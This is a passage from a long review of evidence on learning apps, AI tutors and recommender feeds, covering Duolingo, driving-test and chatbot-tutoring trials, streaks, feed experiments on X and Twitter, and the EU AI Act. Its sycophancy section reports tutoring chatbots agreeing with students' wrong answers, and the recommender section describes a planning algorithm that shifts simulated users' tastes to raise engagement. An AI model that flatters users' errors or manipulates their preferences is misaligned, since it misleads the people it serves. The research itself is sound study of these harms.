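Duolingo showed students its estimates of how well they remembered the words in each skill as bars, which turned gold when the words were supposedly fresh in memory. Before Duolingo introduced a new model for these estimates, many students had told the company that they practised old material "just to keep the tree gold", referring to the app's map of skills. Settles and Meeder then randomly assigned nearly a million students to see either the old or the new estimates for six weeks. With the new estimates, next-day return to practice fell by 7.3%, while other activity hardly changed. Settles and Meeder took the fall as a good sign and kept the model.

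Several months later, students complained that some words faded from gold quickly however often they practised them, because the model had learned extreme difficulty ratings for those words. Settles and Meeder removed the ratings in a second experiment with 3.3 million students, and the rate at which students returned the next day for any activity rose by 12%. Both experiments are impressive, but they measured whether students came back, not how much French they knew.

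Upadhyay, Lancashire and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale randomized experiments reveals that machine learning-based instruction helps people memorize*, measured memory among about 50,700 people in Germany who were using an app to study for the written driving test. One group got questions at random and another got easier questions first. For the third, an algorithm showed each new question once and then picked questions in proportion to the chance that the learner had forgotten them, so a question with a 25% chance of recall was about two and a half times as likely to appear as one with a 71% chance. The trial built on a method that Tabibian, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing human learning via spaced repetition optimization*, had tested on existing data from a language platform, without assigning anyone to a schedule.

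Allowing for how long and how often people studied, learners with the algorithm remembered the material about 69% longer. The engagement figures tell a different story:

| Comparison | Forgetting | Return visits |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life regression against Leitner's system | Not measured | Practice down 7.3% |
| Half-life regression without word ratings against with them | Not measured | Any activity up 12% |
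| Driving app, algorithm against random order | Rate 48% lower | 51% more likely within 4–7 days |
| Driving app, algorithm against easy questions first | Rate 40% lower | About the same |

Asking easy questions first brought people back almost as well as the algorithm did, but those people forgot faster. A company that looked only at return visits could have chosen either method.

The memory result also has a weakness, because Upadhyay and colleagues excluded everyone who used the app for less than two days, and learners with the algorithm were more likely than the others to quit in that time. The reason for the exclusion was that no schedule can help someone who is cramming. After all exclusions, about 15% of the people originally assigned to the algorithm remained in the comparison, against 17% of the random group and 22% of the easy-first group. If those who found the questions hardest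 left first, the algorithm would look better than it was. The trial also measured recall in the app, not at the test centre. Even so, it is far better evidence for case A than a count of daily users.

### A chatbot as a crutch

Chatbots can help learners with problems that no flashcard covers, but they can also solve those problems for them. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how access to a chatbot affects learning among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher first reviewed a mathematics topic. Pupils then practised with their books alone, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a guarded version. The guarded version had the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes supplied by teachers, and was instructed to give hints but not the answer. Finally, all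 the pupils took an exam without books or laptops, in which each problem closely resembled a practice problem.

Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of the pupils with books gives:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, no help |
|---|---|---|
| Books only | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores and had no detectable effect on exam scores. A school that looked only at homework would have seen large gains from both products.

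Bastani and colleagues think the plain chatbot harmed pupils' exam results because pupils used it as a crutch and skipped the work that would have taught them. Although the chatbot was right only 51% of the time when asked "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, the harm was not clearly greater for problems where it tended to reason badly. The pupils didn't think they had learned less, the same kind of misjudgement that students make about interleaved practice.

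It would be odd to say that anyone manipulated these learners, because the chatbot openly did what they asked and its designers had told it to act as a tutor. Software can therefore leave learners worse off without manipulating them. A tutor might also help a pupil learn fractions by tricking them. Exam scores can show whether a tutor provides the benefit its defenders claim, but not whether it was honest about its methods.

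A plain chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Half could use ChatGPT. These students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others on an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later, they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, although a gap of that size could more easily have arisen by chance. Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since more students in the ChatGPT group admitted to breaking the test's rules. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

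How the students used the chatbot probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish trial. According to the logs, 56% of the students with access asked it to explain concepts and 29% asked it to draft text. Among those who used it, the students who mostly let it write for them handed in better essays that day, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote alone a week later. Students chose how to use it, so this comparison is weaker than the main one. The tasks also differed. A clear explanation can help someone a lot in learning what gene editing is, but a pupil who has to solve combinatorics problems on an exam needs practice solving them.

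### Larger and longer trials

The largest gain in a trial of ordinary courses came from letting teachers decide what the AI should do. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Instructors designed their own tools, including coaches that ask questions, practice generators and role-plays with simulated companies. Randomly chosen classes started using the tools at once, and the others started a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 63% of the comparison group. Averaging by class gives a gain of 0.26 standard deviations.

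Engagement and course ratings didn't detectably change, and both estimates were slightly negative. A company that kept only features that raise engagement or satisfaction would not have kept these tools. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the extra thought instructors put into their courses while designing the tools, though the distinction may not matter to a school.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, isolate the use of a learner model to plan what comes next, which is the part of a tutor this dispute is mostly about. They taught Python to pupils at ten high schools in Taipei for five months. All the pupils had the same lessons and chatbot. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while a program chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half. The program estimated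 each pupil's starting level, the highest level she could reach and how fast she learned from her attempts, her edits to her code and the quality of her questions to the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems, gave her the first problem of the best one, and planned again after she had solved it.

Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those given the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices. The gain was 0.22 for beginners and almost zero for pupils who already knew some Python. Pupils with the adaptive order completed about as many problems as the others, but spent more time on them and made more attempts. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain. But engagement wasn't randomly assigned, and they say moderately strong unmeasured differences between pupils could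 account for the link between engagement and exam scores.

Other trials answer narrower questions. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,383 people to an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos before a test modelled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The two kinds of tutoring had equivalent effects overall, although equivalence wasn't established for the verbal questions alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost seven cents a session. But no group spent the hour only doing practice problems, so the trial doesn't show how much the conversation added. It also tested people only immediately afterwards.

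*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) compared an AI tutor under human supervision with human tutors alone, for 165 British pupils. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education website Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Khanmigo coaches pupils and is set not to give answers.

| Trial | Compared with | Test | Difference |
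|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Books | Exam alone, same session | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Books | Exam alone, same session | None detectable |
| Contractor and Reyes | Study without AI | Test alone, a week later | +0.21 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Same kinds of course without the new tools | Exams alone, over full terms | +0.26 to 0.32 SD |
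| Chung and colleagues | Same chatbot, fixed order | Exam alone, after five months | +0.15 SD |
| Northcutt and colleagues | Unrelated videos | Test alone, same session | +6.2 percentage points |
| LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi | Human tutors alone | New problems in later topics | 66.2% solved against 60.7% |
| *One Click Away* | Pupils not assigned to Khanmigo | School maths achievement | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |

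The last row is probably the best guide to what a school should expect if it buys a tutor and fits it into the timetable. A gain of 0.07 standard deviations would move an average pupil past about 3% of her peers. That is worth having if the tutor is cheap, but it is much less than companies tend to advertise.

Scores inside a tutor can also rise without any later benefit. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested "mastery" practice in mathematics, which requires three right answers in a row. The rule got more pupils to three in a row, but by itself it didn't improve their scores on a delayed test. The most encouraging delayed results came from adding AI help after mistakes, but they were only marginally significant.

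### Tutors that agree with a wrong answer

Confirmation bias also matters most when learners make mistakes. Suppose a pupil believes that a longer decimal is always bigger, so she thinks 0.35 is bigger than 0.4. Let V be her confidence in this rule, starting at 0.8. Like the biased café diner, she learns at a rate of 0.3 from evidence that supports the rule and 0.1 from evidence that contradicts it. If the tutor corrects her every time, each correction removes a tenth of her remaining confidence, and V falls below 0.5 after five.

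If the tutor agrees with her one time in ten, her confidence in the misconception settles at about 0.25, compared with 0.1 for an unbiased learner. If it agrees one time in four, her confidence settles at 0.5, compared with 0.25 for an unbiased learner, and further corrections at the same rate won't lower it. A tutor that is usually right can therefore leave her half-confident in a misconception.

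Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Check My Work?* (2025), Chuck Arvin asked five OpenAI models questions in the role of a student. When the student mentioned a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right answer raised it by a similar amount. The effect was about 8 points for GPT-4o and up to 30 for GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model, and cheap tutoring apps have an obvious reason to use small models. Companies have since replaced these models, and the students were simulated, so the results can't show what today's pupils come to believe.

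Sycophancy produces the kind of error that the mistake account describes. The pupil ends up surer of something false, and she trusts the chatbot partly because she thinks it is checking her work. But that account also requires someone to intend the error, and training a chatbot to earn users' approval can have this effect without anyone at the company wanting her to get decimals wrong. Klenk's account fits better, because it requires only that the developers sought her approval without caring whether the chatbot's replies gave her good reason for it.

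Making a tutor keep its answer whenever a student disputes it would be a poor remedy. The tutors in StudentBench had a button for disputing an answer, and students who had GPT-5.4 mini used it on about 11% of the quantitative practice problems they answered. Northcutt and colleagues didn't check whether the student or the tutor was right. In the Turkish trial, pupils who doubted the plain chatbot would often have been right to do so. A tutor needs a way to determine when to keep its answer, and the guarded tutor had one because teachers had supplied the solution to every problem.

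It also helps if the pupil finds the contradiction herself. A tutor could ask her to place 0.35 and 0.4 on a number line before telling her anything. Before helping, Chung and colleagues' chatbot similarly asks pupils what they have tried. A pupil who tends to discount other people's corrections may find her own drawing harder to dismiss, and she will have learned a way to check the next pair of decimals without a tutor.

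### Reminders and streaks

Case C, the language app, uses a different regularity to bring learners to the lesson. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications* (Kevin Yancey and Burr Settles, 2020) describes how Duolingo chose the wording of its daily reminders. A bandit algorithm tries several options and gradually favours those that work best. "Sleeping" means that some options aren't always available, since a message about a streak makes sense only for someone who has one. "Recovering" means that a message regains its effect after a period without use, as learners' habituation to it wears off.

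The algorithm represents this with a penalty that halves at a fixed interval. Suppose message A normally scores 4 and message B scores 2, and that the penalty for a message just sent is 3 and halves every ten days. The day after A is sent, its score is 4 − 3 × 2^(−1/10), or about 1.2, so B is the better choice. If A isn't sent again, its score recovers to 2.5 by the tenth day, which is higher than B's score even when B has no penalty.

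The reminder system also uses the forgetting curve, but it lets a message fade from a student's memory so that she will respond to it again, whereas the flashcard tutor delays reviewing a word until the review will help her learn. Duolingo's new algorithm raised the number of daily users by 0.5% and the retention of new users by 2%, compared with a strong earlier system. Neither figure measures whether anyone's Spanish improved, though people can't learn from an app they have stopped using.

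Streaks give the learner who opens that message something to protect. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found in seven studies (*On or Off Track*, 2023) that people were more likely to continue an activity when a log of their behaviour showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one, even if they had done the same amount. Keeping the streak had become a goal in itself. A broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for the break, and less when they could repair it. Duolingo's "streak freeze", which protects a streak on a missed day, probably helps for the same reason.

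Missing a day of practice resets a learner's streak to zero but has much less effect on memory. For a word with a half-life of 30 days, waiting one more day lowers the chance of recall by about 2%, so a 70% chance becomes roughly 68%. If losing a 200-day streak makes someone give up Spanish, the reset has harmed their learning more than the missed lesson did.

Whether a learner needs daily practice depends on how much she has to review. Suppose her recall of each word has a half-life of 30 days and she reviews it when recall falls to 80%, just under ten days later. With 300 words, about 31 come due each day, so a daily habit suits her. With 20 words, she could review them all in one short session every ten days. To keep a streak, she would also have to open the app on the other nine days, and unless she wants new material, those visits benefit the company more than they help her memory.

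### When time in the app stops tracking proficiency

The evidence doesn't support treating time in a learning app as either progress or waste. Pupils in Taipei who spent longer on each problem did better on the exam. Undergraduates with ChatGPT learned more in the same time. The instructors' tools raised exam scores with no measurable change in engagement, and drivers who got easy questions first returned eagerly but forgot more. Settles and Meeder cite early research suggesting that 34 hours of Duolingo are equivalent to a semester of university Spanish. Even if that is right on average, it doesn't show how much someone learns by repeating lessons she already knows to save a streak.

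Duolingo could test whether streaks help people learn by giving them to a random half of its new Spanish learners. Six months later, it could test everyone it had enrolled, including those who had quit, without the app. If the learners with streaks knew more Spanish, the company would have a good answer to the charge that streaks serve only its own interests. Someone might still object to the nagging, but not to what the learners got for their time.

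Suppose instead that learners with streaks spent 20% more time in the app but knew no more Spanish than those without. People who think manipulation must be hidden would still not object to the streak counter, because everyone can see it. They could object if the company knew this result and kept advertising streaks as a way to learn, because learners would then be relying on an assumption the company knew was false. On the mistake account, a learner's false belief that a 200-day streak means 200 days of progress would matter even before the company knew the result. But the company would have manipulated her only if it had intended her to make that mistake.

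On Klenk's account, if the company then kept the streaks because they raised the number of daily users, it would be disregarding whether they help learners see any reason to practise. Duolingo faced a small choice of this kind in Settles and Meeder's first experiment, and it kept a more accurate model even though fewer people returned to practise. This is only weak evidence that it cared about learning, because Settles and Meeder also believed the model was better for engagement.

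People who think the learner should decide would want the company to show her the result. Some learners might keep their streaks anyway because they enjoy them, just as some people enjoy crosswords that teach them nothing. Other learners would turn the streak off and do their reviews on Sundays.

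## Whether recommenders change what people want, and whether they approve

A man who watches an hour of kitchen knife videos every night may not be sure whether he always liked knives or came to like them because of his feed. Defenders of feeds think recommenders mostly find tastes people already have. Critics think recommenders exploit the ways people learn, and so give users tastes they would not otherwise have had.

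This dispute combines three claims: that feeds get people to spend more time on them, that they change what people want, and that they do it through regularities in how people learn. A feed could increase use just by serving existing tastes well. It could also change someone's tastes just by informing them, for example that competitive knife-making exists. The evidence that feeds increase use is good, the evidence that they change what people want is mixed, and there is hardly any direct evidence that they do it through regularities in learning.

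### Three ways a taste could change

A designer who wants to predict changes in taste could start from psychological effects such as mere exposure, the tendency to like what has become familiar. Curmei and colleagues cite as evidence an experiment in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, such as a smoke filter, in various proportions. Each extra exposure raised people's rating of a product's proportions by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the rise was 0.03 points.

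That difference is relevant to concerns about covert influence because it suggests that exposure works best when people don't think about it. But noticing that a product is unfamiliar differs from noticing that someone is trying to change your tastes, and people don't have strong feelings about the shape of a smoke filter.

Operant conditioning is learning from the consequences of one's actions. Curmei and colleagues model it using surprise, as in the café rule. If a sports clip is better than the user's recent experience led her to expect, she comes to like sport more, and if it is worse, she comes to like it less. In simulations, a recommender that always picks the item with the highest predicted rating produces booms and busts in the user's preferences. She likes sport more and more until her expectations catch up. Then a slightly dull clip disappoints her, the recommender keeps showing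 her sport anyway, and she ends up with hardly any preference at all. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings, which may mean that the model is wrong.

In hedonic adaptation, pleasure returns to its usual level. In one study, students' happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. Curmei and colleagues model this as a steady drift back to the user's baseline tastes, regardless of what the feed shows.

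The effects can also combine. Suppose a user's baseline liking for sport is 0 and a feed shows her only sport, which has a value of 1. If exposure closes 10% of the gap to 1 each round and adaptation closes 1% of the gap to 0, her liking settles at 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. If exposure then stops, her liking halves after 69 rounds. Without adaptation, the liking would last until something else replaced it.

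Curmei and colleagues recommend that companies check these models against their records, but did not do so themselves. Under mere exposure, a user's ratings should stay fairly steady while the content she likes changes, whereas under operant conditioning her ratings should rise and fall.

### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll and colleagues, who proposed keeping users within "safe shifts", try to learn how tastes change from users' choices instead of assuming a psychological theory. Their method has five steps:

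1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed each user and what she picked.
2. Train a neural network to predict her next pick. The network first estimates her current tastes, then applies an assumed rule that people are more likely to pick items they value more.
3. Let a new recommender choose items for a simulated version of her, sample a pick, add it to her record, and repeat. This predicts how her tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has released yet.
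4. Estimate the tastes she would have under a baseline. One baseline is the tastes she started with. Another is the tastes she would develop if a recommender showed her items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural preference shifts".
5. Score the items she picked by her new tastes and again by her baseline tastes. A large gap is a warning that the recommender may be changing her in ways she wouldn't want.

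They then build the warning into the objective by adding the three scores together. Suppose a feed has given a user a taste for political quarrels:

| Post | Value by her new tastes | By her initial tastes | By her tastes under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrel | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Gardening tip | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

A recommender that maximises engagement picks the quarrel, while the penalised one picks the gardening tip.

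Carroll and colleagues tested the method entirely on simulated users. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with two that plan ahead. The numbers below are total scores over a simulated session:

| Recommender | By current tastes (engagement) | By initial tastes | By tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
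| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner got the most engagement by shifting users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. Its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty cut engagement by 30%, leaving it about 8% below the short-sighted recommender's. A company whose recommender doesn't yet plan ahead would therefore lose little engagement by switching to the penalised planner, at least if its users resembled the simulated ones.

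These recommenders were trained on the simulated users' true behaviour, which no company can observe. When Carroll and colleagues used their learned model instead, the penalised recommender still scored higher. But the learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, putting it at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. An auditor who relied on such a model could rank recommenders correctly and still badly underestimate how much the worst one was changing people.

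Carroll and colleagues also set up their simulation so that users with certain tastes were more predictable, which gave the planner an incentive to manipulate users into adopting those tastes. The simulated users also tend to adopt tastes that will be easy to satisfy, and Curmei and colleagues criticise Carroll and colleagues for not discussing whether this effect is relevant to recommenders.

The random baseline also has a problem, because a random feed pulls users towards having no strong tastes in Curmei and colleagues' simulations of mere exposure. An opera lover whose passion faded under a stream of random clips would count as having changed naturally, and a recommender that preserved her passion could incur a penalty. The mathematics doesn't determine which baseline to choose, and choosing one is another way of deciding which version of a person should judge the change.

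### More time on the feed

Real algorithmic feeds increase use. In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 finished the study. Switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations among people who had been using the chronological one. Engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations when users of the algorithmic feed were switched off it, which could be due to chance. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found that a chronological feed lowered engagement.

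People may want to spend that extra time. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied two ways of reducing use, to find out how much of it people would rather avoid. About 2,000 American adults took part in 2020, according to their policy brief *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*. Temporary incentives to use social media less still had effects after they ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. Letting people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set a limit, so this suggests that many people use these apps more than they plan to.

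From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31% less if they had no self-control problems. They also found that people overlook how habits form and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. These findings are relevant to the lawsuits over addictive design, one of which Meta and Google lost in March 2026, according to Brookings (2026). But the estimate depends on an economic model. It also covers whole apps, so it can't separate the effect of ranking from the effects of notifications or having friends there.

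### When more use means less value

A company that is trying to make people happy can still increase use they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees guests finishing the crisps and refills the bowl, though some of them hoped he would take it away.

In their model, a user has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Each item gives her reflective side an average value of v but costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, there is a probability q that she is still interested. Once her interest ends, she wants to leave, but each item has a probability p of getting her impulsive side to continue to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". On average,

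items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when she is interested, and the second covers the time when she is merely stuck. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, the results are:

| Feed | Items per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Interest q = 0.9, moreishness p = 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Same interest, p = 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
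| Same interest, p = 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Same interest, p = 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| More lasting interest, q = 0.933, p = 0 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two feeds both keep her for 15 items, but she gets nothing out of one and a lot out of the other. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it raises p any further in the feed that gives her nothing, she realises that opening the app will leave her worse off and stops using it. The company sees engagement rise steadily until its keenest user suddenly deletes her account. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness can vary, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

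Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping posts may also be better. In the same example, if v rises as much as p, some moreishness helps her, and she does best with about 12 items per session. But sessions are longest at about 24 items, where her net value is zero again.

Nothing in this model changes what she wants, and she doesn't form habits. People can therefore regret the time they spend on a feed that has never changed their tastes, so regret isn't evidence that their tastes have changed. The company isn't knowingly using her weakness for its own ends, though that defence would weaken if the company kept raising p after seeing evidence that she was stuck.

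### Asking people what they want to see

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's feed served people's tastes by surveying 806 users in February 2023, before the platform became X. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

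Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets from the engagement ranking to the chronological selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets from the engagement ranking expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about the opposing side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking increased the time people spent there, so the ranking that kept people on Twitter longer showed them political tweets they said they liked less.

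A defender of the ranking could say that people enjoy political fights but don't like to admit it in a survey. Economists often trust choices over survey answers for this kind of reason. But choices can also mislead, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Someone who reads an angry thread to the end may wish she hadn't seen it.

Stated preferences are closer than clicks to what people would endorse on reflection, but they aren't the same. The users in this study judged tweets one at a time and weren't told how Twitter had picked them. Someone might want to see each of ten angry tweets and still object to a system that picks tweets because they make her angry.

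### Whether feeds change people's views

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence here that an ordinary feed can change people. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party identification and hostility between parties didn't detectably change. The algorithm showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed, and less than half as many posts from news organisations.

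Switching the algorithm off did not move people back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because users who got the algorithm began following conservative activists and would keep seeing their posts in a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, though this comparison used a small subsample. But people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may also have differed from other participants in ways that made them easier to influence.

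This asymmetry affects how we should interpret earlier studies. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts, or showed less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes affected polarisation. Defenders of feeds reasonably cite these results, but the participants had already used the algorithms for years. If a feed's main effects appear early and persist, removing it later will seem to have no effect.

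Experiments that add the suspected influence avoid this problem, and they don't all support the critics. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested slanted video recommendations in a setting modelled on YouTube and found little polarising effect. If feeds quickly pushed people to extremes, one would expect these experiments to show it. Milli and colleagues summarise other research on YouTube, which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from elsewhere, so many of them were probably already looking for that content.

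*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) groups Liu and colleagues' experiments with laboratory studies that may not reflect ordinary use of a platform. The paper's own experiment lasted six months and covered 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. A browser extension changed what participants saw, using one of five alternative rankings. One ranking promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from a range of reliable sources.

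Across all five rankings, an index of hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years in the United States. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the effects might be larger if a platform made the same changes.

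Feeds can therefore move people's political views a little over weeks or months. It is much less clear whether they give people new tastes. The best evidence that they do is that X's algorithm led users to follow accounts they wouldn't otherwise have followed. But the algorithm may have introduced them to activists they would have liked all along. To find out which happened, researchers could show people samples of many kinds of content before the experiment, ask which they would like to see more of, and ask again months later.

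### Whether learning regularities are the cause

The evidence for learning on social media is strongest for posting, where likes serve as the reward. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about fashion and gardening. They assumed that people choose how long to wait between posts by balancing effort against missed likes. In a simple version of this idea, waiting τ days costs C/τ in effort, because quick posting is tiring, and Rτ in missed likes, where R is the average rate of reward. The total is lowest when

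τ = √(C/R)

If likes start arriving four times as fast, the best wait is half as long.

Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or eight hours less, when they had recently been getting likes at a high rate. The model that included learning explained the behavior of about 70% of these users better than one without it. To test whether likes affected how often people posted, Lindström and colleagues had 176 people post memes for 25 minutes and varied how many likes they got. When likes were scarcer, people took about 11% longer between posts. People with many followers responded less to each like, possibly because they were used to getting likes.

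In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) improved the fit of a reward-learning model by adding habit, a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of likes. Among 2,696 Twitter users, frequent posters relied more on habit, though in the main sample this relationship accounted for only about 1% of the variation between people. The researchers found little evidence that users learned faster from good surprises than from bad ones, and they found no link between how people learned and their well-being.

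Both studies provide evidence of reward sensitivity. But the likes came from other users, and the studies measured how often people posted, so they don't show that a ranking algorithm exploits reward sensitivity or that likes change what anyone wants.

People often compare social media to a Skinner box, a cage in which a rat presses a lever for food. They usually worry about variable rewards, which arrive unpredictably. Suppose one visit in five to a feed turns up something good. Five visits in a row will then all be empty about a third of the time by chance, so a user can infer very little from them about whether the feed has got worse. If every visit used to be good, a single empty one would be a clear sign that it had. Unpredictable rewards can therefore keep her checking long after there is nothing left to find.

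This is a plausible explanation for checking, but Lindström and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it. Participants got 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other, so likes were equally unpredictable throughout and only the average changed. Turner and colleagues suggest that intermittent rewards and endless scrolling might make people rely more on habit, but they didn't compare designs with and without these features. A platform could test this by showing two groups the same number of good posts, evenly spaced for one group and randomly spaced for the other.

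The change in views on X may not depend on any of these regularities. A list of followed accounts stays the same until the user edits it, so one evening's choices can shape the feed for years, even if the user's memory of that evening fades. Mere exposure or confirmation bias may add to the effect. Researchers could test this by switching the algorithm off and restoring the old lists for half of the participants. If those participants' views drifted back, the lists were causing most of the change, and if they didn't, the people themselves had probably changed.

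### What other rankings cost

Milli and colleagues used survey answers to build a timeline of the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each person most wanted to see. This timeline contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. When they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without increasing people's exposure to their own side. Nobody scrolled through either timeline, so the study doesn't show how much either would reduce engagement.

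Some companies already use stated preferences, though they still rely mostly on clicks. People rarely answer surveys, so the companies train models to predict how a user would answer. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, experts from seven platforms agreed that adding these predictions to a ranking can make users more likely to stay.

A chronological feed is the simplest alternative. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled its effects on a whole network and estimated that people would share an average of 1.5 fewer posts. Debate would also become less segregated, because attention would spread more evenly across the accounts people already followed.

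| Change to the feed | Who experienced it | Cost in engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on preference shifts (Carroll and colleagues) | Simulated users | 30%, compared with planning ahead without it |
| Stated-preference timeline (Milli and colleagues) | Nobody yet | Not measured |
| Predicted survey answers added to the ranking | Users of several platforms | Can improve retention |
| Chronological feed on X (Gauthier and colleagues) | Real users for seven weeks | 0.06 standard deviations, possibly chance |
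| Five alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | Real users for six months | 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, but a gain of 0.32 on X |

The gain on X is surprising, since one would expect any change to an engagement-maximising feed to reduce use. It suggests that X could have had both less hostility and more use. A company can't assume that its current ranking is the best possible for its profits, let alone for its users.

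Participants didn't necessarily approve of Stray and colleagues' rankings. On average, they reported slightly worse experiences, mostly with the added news and with posts that challenged political stereotypes. Some changes may be good for a society even if its members don't want them from their phones. The participants had agreed to join an experiment, but a platform that quietly made its users less partisan would be changing them without their permission, even if it had good reasons. It could instead offer the ranking as an optional setting.

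People used social media less when Allcott and colleagues let them set screen-time limits in advance, so a feed could also let a user choose on Sunday what she wants to see late on Tuesday night. This would give more weight to her considered preferences than to whatever she taps when she is tired. If such controls removed all the use that comes from poor self-control, a company could lose nearly a third of its users' time, which may make it hesitate to offer them.

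## Where legislators and courts have drawn the line

Legislators and courts have begun to impose some of the limits that companies hesitate to set themselves. Each rule addresses a specific problem, such as secrecy, harm or a lack of consent, and none adopts a general theory of manipulation. The problem a rule addresses makes it resemble one of the philosophers' accounts and affects whether it could apply to a flashcard tutor, a feed or a streak.

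### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1) of the European Union's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation. Both took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

Point (a) is about techniques. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, splits this ban into four conditions and requires all of them:

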